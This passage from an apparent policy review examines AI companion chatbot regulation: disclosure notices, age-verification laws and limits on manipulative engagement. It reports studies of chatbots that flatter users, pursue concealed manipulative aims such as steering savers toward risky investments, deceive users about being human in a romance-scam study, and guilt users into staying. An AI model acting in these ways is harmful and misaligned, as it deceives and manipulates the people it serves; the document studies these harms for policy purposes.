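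The warnings had no detectable effect on the chatbot's influence. People warned that it might be flattering them were about as sure they were right as people who weren't warned, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood. They also suggest that people may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.

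The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to treat improvements smaller than 0.15 standard deviations as negligible. The plain banner's results fit that limit closely. For the stronger warnings, the confidence intervals for how right people felt extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. The study asked people what they should do about the dispute but did not measure whether they later apologised.

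### When people believe that their partner is human

The evidence looks different when people would otherwise think the chatbot was human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed in with a chatbot that argued against it. Some knew that it was an AI, while others thought they were writing to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

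Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points in the first group and about 13 in the second. The researchers had predicted the reverse, because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine. Instead, participants who knew they were talking to an AI rated it as less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to decide.

The analysis may exaggerate this gap because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, removing them from only one group would raise that group's average. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and starting beliefs, which is reassuring, but these measures don't capture suspicion. In the worst case, where none of them changed their minds at all, including them would have reduced the gap from about 6 points to under 2, so the direction of the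 result is more certain than its size.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found no gap in an earlier experiment with a similar design, reported in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They told 955 people that they were debating either an AI or an "expert", and the chatbot weakened conspiracy beliefs about equally in both groups. But "expert" only implied a human, and in later comments just 45% of that group clearly described their partner as human. Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons the results differ: people may care more about who advises them on health, and they may have become warier of AI.

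The strongest effect on behaviour comes from a field experiment on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, reported by Luo and colleagues in 2019. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient human staff. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%, and customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it. That chatbot was far less capable than today's, and customers may be more used to such calls now. The result still matters because it concerns real purchases by people who had reason to expect a human.

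Studies from before 2025 also found that labels affect how people judge support and advice. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* recounts work by Yin and colleagues (2024) in which people generally rated AI replies as more supportive than human ones, but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. With accurate labels, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by AI and humans. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), readers rated advice as less reliable and less empathic when it was labelled as AI-written, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations.

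These labels mostly changed people's ratings of a message. The evidence on persuasion was already weaker then. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises Huang and Wang's 2023 review of 121 experiments, in which AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour about equally. AI was less effective only at changing people's intentions.

More recent work has found that an AI label also makes replies seem less empathetic. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which every reply came from an AI, and people rated replies as more empathetic when they were labelled as human. An identity notice may therefore make a companion's replies slightly less comforting. This could benefit users if it leads them to call a friend, but not if it only makes them feel worse.

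Disclosure can also reduce trust in the people and organisations that use AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested this in 13 experiments. According to Akpinar and colleagues' summary, disclosure consistently reduced trust in whoever had used the AI, because others saw the practice as less legitimate. This matters for an employee who sends AI drafts to customers, but much less for a companion app, where no human takes credit for the messages. The loss of trust still gives businesses a reason to make their notices inconspicuous.

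In the romance-scam study *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners for a week and received no notice that one was an AI. They believed both were human and trusted the AI more. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% (about ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (about four) for the human. One participant briefly suspected that the partner was an AI and asked, but accepted a false explanation.

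These numbers are small, and the two partners recommended different apps. More importantly, no group learned in advance that one partner was an AI, so the study doesn't measure what a notice would have prevented. After learning that there had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Participants could evidently interpret the clues once they knew, which is some reason to think an early notice would have helped.

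On this evidence, California's reasonable-person test requires the notice in the conversations where it is most likely to have an effect. New York requires the notice for everyone, so it also reaches people who are confused when most others wouldn't be. This broader requirement imposes little burden, but its supporters can't assume it will weaken the chatbot's influence on everyone else.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

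An intent disclosure tells people what a chatbot has been instructed to achieve, rather than what it is. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group, the card stated that the chatbot's goal was to change the participant's opinion, named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions. The card also stated that the chatbot had been instructed to hide this goal.

Persuasion fell by half, with estimated reductions on all 60 issues. Participants argued back more in their heads and rated the chatbot as more manipulative. They weren't noticeably angrier, but they wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. They also stayed in the conversation slightly longer than the control group, so the smaller effect wasn't due to their leaving early.

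The study can't separate the effects of the different parts of this disclosure. Learning that a chatbot has orders to conceal its purpose would make most people suspicious, and an operator that gave no such orders would have none to disclose. A plain statement such as "this chatbot argues for lower taxes" might therefore have a smaller effect.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more elaborate disclosure that appeared during the conversation. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about savings towards risky investments. For about half the participants, the interface showed a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface also tagged manipulative replies, and users could click to see the tactic and the hidden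 aim.

The disclosures cut the shift in beliefs towards the chatbot's aim by 78%, from 15.3 points to 3.3. They also lowered trust in the chatbot's intentions by 0.84 standard deviations but people's plans to act on its advice by only 0.52, which is further evidence that trust and reliance don't change by the same amount.

Even with the tags in view, fewer than 5% of people's messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 40% continued the conversation without resistance. The study required at least seven messages, so it doesn't show how many people would otherwise have closed the app.

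This method would be difficult to turn into a legal duty. The tags were accurate because the chatbot recorded its tactic and aim before each reply, and the interface took the tags from that record. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two human reviewers agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance. So an outside watchdog couldn't yet supply reliable tags. An operator could record the same information, but one that wanted to manipulate its users would have little reason to show it.

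A warning about bias has a smaller effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, for instance about rent control, with a chatbot that tried to correct it. Some first read that the chatbot was biased against their political party. Those who read the strongest version of this message wrote and argued more, and changed their minds 28% less than the control group.

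Resistance also had a drawback in this experiment. The chatbot was designed to correct mistakes, so resisting it left people with less accurate beliefs. The same is true of Ballot and colleagues' debates about COVID-19. A notice that reduces persuasion makes people less likely to accept good arguments as well as bad ones, and none of these studies suggests that users reliably tell the two apart.

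### Does a notice have to be news?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their results by proposing that a disclosure works when it tells people something they don't already know. This fits their experiment, because nearly everyone knew that the chatbot was an AI and few would have known its instructions. It also fits the sales calls. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images made people believe the images' claims less, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. That fits too, because someone scrolling past a picture may well not know how it was made.

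In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Almost 95% of those who saw an AI label thought that an AI had written the argument, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. The label gave many people new information, and they believed it, but it had no significant effect on how far the argument changed their views.

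Two details qualify this result. The label described the author as an "expert AI model", and the word "expert" may have added as much credibility as "AI" removed. Older participants also responded less to arguments labelled as written by AI than to those attributed to a human expert. Across the whole sample, though, learning that an AI had written the argument did not appear to make people more likely to reject it.

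The table compares the main experiments on persuasion and influence. The second column relies partly on judgment, because researchers did not always ask participants what they knew beforehand.

| Notice | New to most people? | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on a persuasive chatbot (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No | None measurable |
| "AI, not human" banner on a flattering chatbot (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Almost certainly not | None detectable |
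| AI label in place of a false human identity (Ballot and colleagues) | Yes | Nearly halved |
| AI label in place of "expert" (Boissin and colleagues) | For many | None significant |
| AI label on a written argument (Gallegos and colleagues) | Yes | None significant |
| Warning that the chatbot flatters (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Probably for many | None detectable, though trust fell |
| The chatbot's persuasive instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Yes | Halved |
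| Bias against the user's party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | For many | Down 28% |
| Manipulative tactics and hidden aims (Smith and colleagues) | Yes | Down 78% |

A notice seems to make a chatbot less persuasive only if it tells people something new, and even then not always. In the table, no notice that told people what they already knew reduced the chatbot's influence, and neither did three notices that were new to many people.

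All the successful disclosures also gave people a reason to think that the chatbot was working against them, which may explain why they worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison's results support this explanation. Warnings of bias against the reader's own party reduced persuasion significantly more than a general message that chatbots have biases which their makers try to correct. A warning about flattery gives people no such reason, because a chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel doesn't feel like an opponent. This explanation is an inference from a handful of experiments with different topics and designs, so a direct test could overturn it.

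When a chatbot itself tells people something they already know, it may still affect how much they like it and how close they feel to it. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15 two short conversations about being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it said that AI doesn't experience feelings and gave calmer, more general advice. The children could tell that both were chatbots, but they rated the second as less trustworthy (3.64 against 3.95 out of 5) and felt less close to it (2.83 against 3.62).

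Only one sentence in the second conversation mentioned that AI has no feelings, but the rest was also cooler in tone, which may explain most of the result. Kim and colleagues describe the two chatbots as similarly helpful, although the average helpfulness ratings, 4.29 and 3.88, are further apart than the trust ratings. A colder chatbot may therefore be less useful to a child as well as less appealing. The children who preferred the warmer one also reported more stress and anxiety and worse relationships with family and friends.

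*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) found the reverse in adults. People who read simulated conversations liked and trusted chatbots less, on average, when the chatbots behaved like companions, for example by validating the user's feelings or claiming a personal bond. In both studies, people judged someone else's conversation, which is probably a poor guide to how it feels to take part.

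If the children's reaction carries over to real use, and the sentence about feelings contributed to it, where a notice appears may matter as much as what it says. A character that mentions being an AI changes the conversation in a way that a banner does not. This might do more to limit attachment, but it could also upset users.

### What an intent disclosure could add for companions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding intent disclosures to identity notices and point to the EU's rules on political advertising as a model. Those rules, which don't cover chatbots, require political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. When an advertiser uses personal data to choose its audience, people must also be told the main reasons they are seeing the advertisement.

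This seems a sensible extension for a campaign chatbot, because the instructions are short, the goal is specific, and voters can judge the disclosure for themselves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because operators would otherwise write their own descriptions and could make them misleading.

Companion apps are a harder case. Quoting an instruction to discourage people from leaving would give users a clear reason for suspicion, but the character may flatter or cling without any such instruction because training has rewarded replies that people like. The operator could then publish all its instructions without revealing the tendency that matters most. It could add a general warning about flattery, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment that kind of disclosure lowered trust without detectably lowering influence. A legislature that wants less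 flattering companions would probably achieve more by regulating their replies than by requiring operators to disclose the flattery.

### Who and what the experiments leave out

Most participants in the recent experiments were British or American adults who had signed up for online surveys. Only Kim and colleagues studied minors, and those children read a conversation instead of having one. The study compared two complete styles of talking, so it can't isolate the effect of the notice that many states require for minors.

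None of these experiments tested a notice on people who already had a companion chatbot. Someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year has much more at stake than someone who has just started using a chatbot. The long-term user may ignore the notice because they already know the character isn't human, or find it painful for the reasons Laestadius and Campos-Castillo give.

Nearly all of the recent evidence also comes from text. A spoken notice lasts only a few seconds, while the human-sounding voice continues. Luo and colleagues' study of sales calls suggests that a spoken disclosure can have a large effect, but those calls were brief business conversations with an older kind of chatbot.

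Finally, the experiments measured people's reactions within minutes. Longer trials are possible. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But the trial didn't test the effect of identity notices.

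A company with a companion app could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning new users different notices and following them for several months. In New York it couldn't lawfully leave any group without a notice, but it could compare the required minimum with a notice at every session, or a plain statement with one that also discloses the company's aims. In California it could probably give some adults no notice, provided no reasonable person would mistake its character for a human.

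## Minors: knowing a user's age and restricting access

Rules for minors protect a child only if the operator treats that child as a minor. The laws differ widely in how much an operator must do to find out a user's age. SB 243's rules for minors apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, while New York's S9051B will require operators to check every user's age before offering them certain features.

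### Five knowledge standards

Suppose a 15-year-old says she is 21 when she signs up for a companion app, then tells the app's character about a ninth-grade maths test. The table starts with the standard that requires the least of the operator. The answers are interpretations and assume that each law applies to the app.

| Standard | Where it applies | Does the law protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | California's SB 243, probably until 31 December 2026 | Probably not, unless the company noticed the remark |
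| Knowledge or reason to know | Most of the state companion laws | Probably, once she mentions ninth grade |
| A duty to estimate age | Colorado; Georgia, in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content | Yes, if the estimate is right |
| Determine age or protect everyone | California's SB 1119 | Yes, if the age check is right or the operator treats all users as children |
| No restricted features without a check | New York's S9051B | Yes, unless she passes the check as an adult |

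An actual-knowledge standard gives operators a reason not to ask users their age. If a girl reveals in a chat that she is a minor, her message is on the company's servers, but the company can plausibly argue that it doesn't know what millions of private chats contain. That argument is weaker if its advertising system has already labelled her a teenager.

In its *Comments on CA SB 976 Rulemaking* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA urges California to keep the standard for social media because of the constitutional problems with age verification. The standard also spares operators from collecting age data about everyone.

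Under a reason-to-know standard, an operator can't ignore obvious hints about a user's age, but other hints may be unclear. A user who mentions homework could be a teacher or a university student. Mentioning a ninth-grade test is much stronger evidence that the user is a minor. Tobey and colleagues name only Colorado and Georgia as going further, by requiring "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age.

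Under SB 1119, an operator that doesn't determine its users' ages must treat them all as children. It can lift the one-hour session limit for a user only if it has actual knowledge that the person is an adult. It must also apply the limits on romantic replies to everyone, so a company selling AI girlfriends is unlikely to choose this option.

In the text of SB 1119 on GovBuddy, the July 2027 start date doesn't apply to the section on determining users' ages. Eichen and Leong say the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operators may therefore have to determine which users are children six months before most of their duties toward those users begin.

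### The age signal from the phone

SB 1119 relies mainly on another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025) reproduces the version that Newsom signed in October 2025. Under that version, the signal works as follows:

1. The person who sets up a phone, tablet or computer enters the user's birth date or age.
2. The operating system converts it into one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
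3. When someone downloads and launches an app, the app's developer must request the bracket.
4. The operating system or app store sends the bracket, without the birth date.
5. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

A developer must override the age signal if it has its own "clear and convincing" information that the user's age is different. One remark about ninth grade might not meet that standard, but months of conversations about school, together with a school email address, could.

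The signal's main weakness is that nobody has to prove the age they enter. The law assumes that an adult sets up the device, but a 15-year-old with a new phone can enter any birth date. A shared device can also send the wrong age bracket, such as the mother's when her son is chatting on the family tablet. The law doesn't hold the developer liable when someone other than the registered user is using the device.

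Even so, the signal should work fairly well for younger children, because parents usually set up their devices and have little reason to lie. Families also enter an age once instead of sending documents to every app. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* links the law to a wider move away from checks by individual sites, and cites a data breach at the messaging service Discord as an example of the risks of such checks.

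Many phones won't provide an age signal at first, because operating system companies have until 1 July 2027 to let people enter an age on devices set up before 2027. Until then, chatbot operators may often need another way to determine a user's age, even in their apps.

### Why the web needs another method

The age signal goes to apps, so a companion chatbot opened in a web browser doesn't receive it. Legislators removed a requirement to make the signal available to websites, according to *California AB 1043* by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult entertainment industry's trade association.

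When an operator can't get an age from the signal, SB 1119 applies the standard in California's 2024 social media law, SB 976, which requires an operator to have "reasonably determined" that a user isn't a minor. In May 2026, the state attorney general proposed rules for making that determination and, according to the California Department of Justice, must adopt them by 1 January 2027. Eichen and Leong explain that the proposal would let operators use face analysis, government identification, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

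The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains what would not be enough:

- the user's own statement that they are an adult
- a minimum age in the terms of service
- a payment method that minors can also use
- a face scan without reasonable precautions against photographs and recorded or altered video
- a check with an inconclusive result

The operator would also have to consider everything else it knows about the user. If its marketing data suggests that the user is 15, the operator can't rely on a face scan that suggests 19 without explaining the conflict.

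Government identification couldn't be the only way to prove age, because some adults don't have any and others don't want to give it to an online company. Adults whom the system wrongly treats as minors, or can't classify, would have a right to appeal.

The two California routes are inconsistent. On the website, the 15-year-old's statement that she is 21 has no effect. If she entered the same false age when she set up her phone, the resulting signal would give the app's operator "actual knowledge" that she is an adult, and the draft rules would let the operator rely on it unless it had clear and convincing information to the contrary. This is reasonable where parents set up the phone, but teenagers who set up their own can easily avoid the check.

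### What New York demands

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lets an operator avoid its age check by turning off the twelve restricted features for everyone. For operators that keep the features, it uses the age-check rules for New York's law on addictive social media feeds. Where those rules aren't in effect, the method must reasonably guard against evasion and keep little data. An operator may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not their word alone that they are an adult.

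Operators must also offer more than one method of checking age. At least one must either avoid government identification or let the user remain anonymous to the operator. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, describes a slightly stricter rule, that one method must not rely on government identification. The law's wording would allow an outside company to inspect a passport and tell the operator only that its owner is an adult. This would keep the user's name from the operator, but it wouldn't help an adult without a passport or driving licence.

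The operator must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the operator to keep it. The operator may presumably keep the result, since otherwise it would have to repeat the check at every visit.

The age signal that phones send to apps in California probably doesn't meet New York's conditions for treating a user as an adult, because nobody has verified the age. A national app that accepts the signal in California will need another age check for New Yorkers who want the restricted features.

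The privacy group EPIC's *SB 976 Rulemaking Comments* (2026) support age checks for harmful features but oppose requiring them to use a whole service, since that would burden people's ability to speak and find information. New York's law formally follows this approach, but its list of features that require a check includes outputs that imply a personal relationship. A companion app may therefore be unable to offer much companionship to an adult who refuses the check.

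### How often age estimates are wrong

Face analysis software estimates age from a photograph or a live image. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests such software, reported in 2024 that the average error on the same set of photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

An average error of three years in estimating age from a face matters little for a 50-year-old, but it can easily lead to a 17-year-old being classed as an adult or a 20-year-old as a minor. Australia's government-commissioned trial of age checks found in 2025 that face estimates were less reliable for people within two or three years of the age limit. Average error doesn't measure how many minors pass as adults, because that depends on the users' ages and how cautious the operator is.

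Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and its system passes 5% of the minors as adults and wrongly flags 10% of the adults as minors. At these invented error rates, the system would miss 5 minors and flag 90 adults.

| System's result | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Passes as an adult | 5 | 810 |
| Flagged as a possible minor | 95 | 90 |

If 100 of 1,000 users are minors, a system that correctly classifies 95% of minors and 90% of adults will flag 95 minors and 90 adults. Five minors get through, and almost half of the 185 people flagged are adults who must prove their age. If only 20 of the 1,000 users were minors, the system would flag 19 minors and 98 adults, and one minor would get through.

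An operator can let fewer minors through by raising the threshold, for example by accepting only faces that look at least 25. More adults in their early twenties would then have to show identification. No threshold reduces both kinds of error at once, so a legislature that requires operators to miss very few children is also choosing to inconvenience more young adults.

In the same example, starting with an estimate would leave only 185 people needing a further check, whereas an identification requirement would apply to all 1,000. Whether that is better for privacy depends on how people feel about face scans, since everyone would have to take one.

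California's draft rules would require operators to publish figures on how well their methods identify minors. The requirement, as the California Department of Justice describes it, doesn't cover the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors. Regulators should ask for both figures, because an operator could score perfectly on the first by flagging every user as a minor.

### Safeguards, Connecticut's rule and outright bans

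Most state laws allow an operator to offer a chatbot to a user it knows is a minor, but they require safeguards, such as reasonable measures against sexual content or emotional manipulation.

Connecticut bans operators from offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, and the ban applies before the child starts chatting. Tobey and colleagues find its list of interactions broader than those in other states. A filter helps the operator only if it makes the harmful interaction so unlikely that a reasonable company wouldn't foresee it.

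This test is hard for a product based on a language model to meet, because the model can produce almost any kind of text and users share ways of getting round filters. A strict reading of the rule would keep nearly every open-ended companion from minors. A court could read it more narrowly by asking what the finished product is likely to do in ordinary use, not what an expert could make the underlying model do.

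Published tests will make more failures foreseeable. If a company knows that similar apps produce fake medical licences, for example, it can foresee that its own might too. This gives companies a good reason to test before release, but it may also discourage them from publishing the results. The safest choice is to offer minors a product with a narrow purpose, or no product.

SB 1119 creates a similar incentive without a ban. Eichen and Leong note that an operator that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. It avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and audits. A small company with few teenage users may find excluding them cheaper than making its chatbot suitable for them.

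### The GUARD Act

The federal GUARD Act would go further and ban minors from using AI companions, however safe the product. The Senate Judiciary Committee backed it unanimously in April 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley reported the amended bill to the Senate on 11 May, and it went on the calendar as number 406. That appears to be its latest step, and it has not become law.

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) would have required accounts and age checks for every AI chatbot. The committee limited that requirement to AI companions, but the bill would still require chatbots generally to disclose that they aren't human.

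The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Hawley's proposed replacement text, would require companies to freeze existing companion accounts on the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment. Users could reopen their accounts by proving they were adults. Companies would also have to verify new users' ages, and repeat age checks periodically.

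Acceptable methods include government identification, a bank or credit card account, and age information from an operating system or app store. Information from a bank, operating system or app store counts only if it derives from verified identification, so California's unverified age signal from phones wouldn't qualify in that category. Companies could also use another commercially reasonable method, but couldn't rely solely on a birth date that the user typed in.

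The committee's version requires periodic age checks, not one for every conversation, and sets a maximum civil penalty of $250,000 per violation. It also sets criminal fines of up to $250,000 for making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it does certain things to minors, such as engaging them in sexually explicit conduct or inducing them to attempt suicide. The Record, a news site, gives a different account, reporting that users would have to prove their age every time they talked to a companion and that fines could reach $100,000.

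It is less clear which products the ban would cover. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the bill's definition covers a chatbot that simulates "emotional interaction" and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general assistant that comforts a teenager after a break-up might qualify, even if it has no name or persona.

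EFF, a digital rights group, makes a similar objection and warns that cautious companies would also block young people from other tools. It adds that parents couldn't consent to their child's use and that users couldn't appeal errors in age estimation. The committee's text doesn't provide for parental consent or appeals. An adult whose face scan failed could try another method if the company offered one, but a 17-year-old whose parents approved would have no lawful way to get access.

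The Record also describes a fear that children would lose access to chatbots for homework or customer service. The committee's version partly addresses this by exempting chatbots that can respond only within a narrow purpose and by limiting the age checks to companions. A homework bot confined to algebra would be exempt, but a general assistant would avoid the age checks only if it did not count as a companion.

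Other members of Congress prefer safeguards. The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, would set child-safety, privacy and parental-control standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A July bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The House has passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, which Gluck and Fryc say would require a notice every three hours that the chatbot isn't human.

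### Age limits in Australia, the UK and the EU

Australia's minimum age of 16, in force since 10 December 2025, applies to social media accounts, not to chatbots in general. Separate industry codes, in effect since March 2026, cover AI companions and require services to keep children from sexually explicit and self-harm material, with age checks where a chatbot can produce it. Services can still let a 14-year-old use a companion that reliably avoids such material.

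The UK's Online Safety Act also focuses on content. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography have had to use "highly effective" age assurance, and Ofcom, the regulator, says this includes AI tools that can generate pornographic material. A sexual role-play app may therefore need to exclude children, but the duty doesn't depend on whether a chatbot acts as a friend.

In November 2025 the European Parliament called for an EU minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions. Unlike the GUARD Act, this limit would let 16- and 17-year-olds use companions without parental consent and 13- to 15-year-olds use them with it. The resolution isn't binding, and Parliament can't turn it into law without a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of member states.

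### Character.AI's own ban

In October 2025, without waiting for a law, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and gradually reduced that limit. Teenagers could still use characters to make stories and videos. To identify users under 18, the company combined its own age-estimation model with checks by an outside firm.

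The company said that fewer than 10% of its users had given an age under 18. The real share was probably higher, because teenagers who wanted unrestricted access already had a reason to enter a false birth date. The ban gave teenagers who had given their real age a reason to do the same, so its success depended heavily on the new age checks.

Some teenagers told reporters they were grieving for their characters. Their reaction is consistent with the concern about attachment that led to the ban, but it also shows that ending access abruptly can hurt. Gradually reducing chat time was a sensible precaution, though a few weeks is short for someone who has confided in a character for a year.

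Character.AI's change shows that a large company can separate open-ended chat from its other products. It is weaker evidence that bans protect teenagers, because those who lost access could turn to another companion app or a general assistant. To judge the effect, researchers would need to know what those teenagers used instead and how they fared, not just how many accounts the company restricted.

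### Privacy, anonymity and lost support

Even some supporters of a ban worry about age checks. Medill reports that US Senator Alex Padilla of California backed the GUARD Act but raised concerns about the privacy and security of its age verification. A leak from a companion app could be especially damaging if it linked a user's passport to their conversations about sex, illness or suicide.

The usual reply to privacy objections is that companies can check age without keeping documents. The GUARD Act would limit the data companies collect and prohibit them from sharing it, and New York requires them to delete it promptly. These rules reduce the harm from a breach, but they can't prevent a company from breaking them or an attacker from intercepting a document before it is deleted. Cryptographic proofs and outside age-checking services offer better protection because the chatbot operator never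 receives the document.

Adults who trust a company's security may still not want it to know who they are. New York lets operators use an age check that keeps users anonymous to them, but doesn't require one if they offer a method that doesn't use government identification. A face scan would meet that requirement, although many people would feel less anonymous after giving one. People who pay by credit card have often identified themselves already, so users of free services lose the most anonymity.

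Bans also affect teenagers who benefit from chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues against age verification and blanket bans because they can cut children off from useful tools. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The Business Council, a New York business group, claimed in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the state's bill would effectively ban minors from important technology.

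The Business Council's claim is too strong for the enacted law, which restricts features but lets minors use a chatbot without them. But an operator that can't reliably remove those features may well exclude minors instead. Ambrose's alternative also has a practical gap, because parental controls work only on accounts identified as a child's, and a 15-year-old who registered as an adult won't have them.

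Supporters of a ban can reply that a chatbot is a risky substitute for help from a person, and that the evidence of benefit is thin. The Stanford finding about suicidal thoughts, for example, came from young adults' own reports. These are fair reasons not to assume that teenagers need companion chatbots, but they don't show that teenagers who lose one will talk to a parent or counsellor. Some may have turned to a chatbot because of trouble at home.

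SB 1119 is meant to preserve some of this help. Its limits on output still allow a chatbot to give a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. But a teenager who can't safely tell their parents about the conversations has no way to extend the default time limits.

Safeguards combined with a modest age check seem better supported than a complete ban on minors. If the product is reasonably safe for everyone, a child who gets past the check still has some protection, whereas one who gets around a ban is using a chatbot designed for adults. The case for a ban is strongest for products whose main purpose is sexual or romantic, because removing the unsuitable parts would leave little for a minor to use.

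## Limits on emotional dependence and manipulative engagement

Most state laws let minors use companion chatbots, so several also limit how a chatbot may try to hold a minor's attention. A manipulative engagement technique is a design or reply that prolongs use by exploiting the user's emotions, for example by making someone feel guilty about leaving. Washington, Oregon and Colorado restrict particular techniques, while New York's S9051B restricts nearly everything that makes a chatbot seem like a friend. China's rules target dependence in adults as well as children. The EU bans harmful manipulation in general, but few companion apps are likely to violate that ban.

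### What apps do to keep people

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. Around 40% of the responses used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some characters tried to make the user feel guilty, some hinted at a photo the user would miss, and some role-played grabbing the user's arm. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics.

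In follow-up experiments with 3,300 US adults, people engaged up to 14 times as much after a manipulative farewell as after a neutral one. The multiple is probably so large because few people write anything after an ordinary goodbye. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than enjoyment did. Participants also recognised the tactics as manipulative and were more inclined to stop using the app, so an operator that prolongs conversations this way may later lose subscribers.

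The Trinity College Dublin evaluation by Rauh and colleagues focused more on the apps' interfaces than on their conversations. The team listed over 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those built to simulate relationships. One researcher followed a script to sign up, use each app for free, pay for a subscription, and cancel it. Two researchers then independently annotated recordings of each app's free and paid use for "dark patterns", meaning interfaces that benefit the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whether or not the designer intended this.

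Researchers studying five apps found 87 cases in which an app misled users or hid or delayed information they needed, and disagreed about only four. All five apps also had substantial dark patterns aimed at increasing revenue and use. The count comes from one scripted user per app, so it doesn't measure how the patterns affected people. But a law limited to what the character writes would miss many of them, including Linky's daily tasks and slot-machine games.

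### Whether people become dependent

In the largest trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

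People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people by the end of the trial. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

Assigned personal conversations slightly increased loneliness, but they tended to produce less dependence than conversations on freely chosen topics. This is some evidence against the idea that emotional talk makes people dependent. The trial is weaker evidence about manipulation, because it didn't include a character that pleaded with people to stay.

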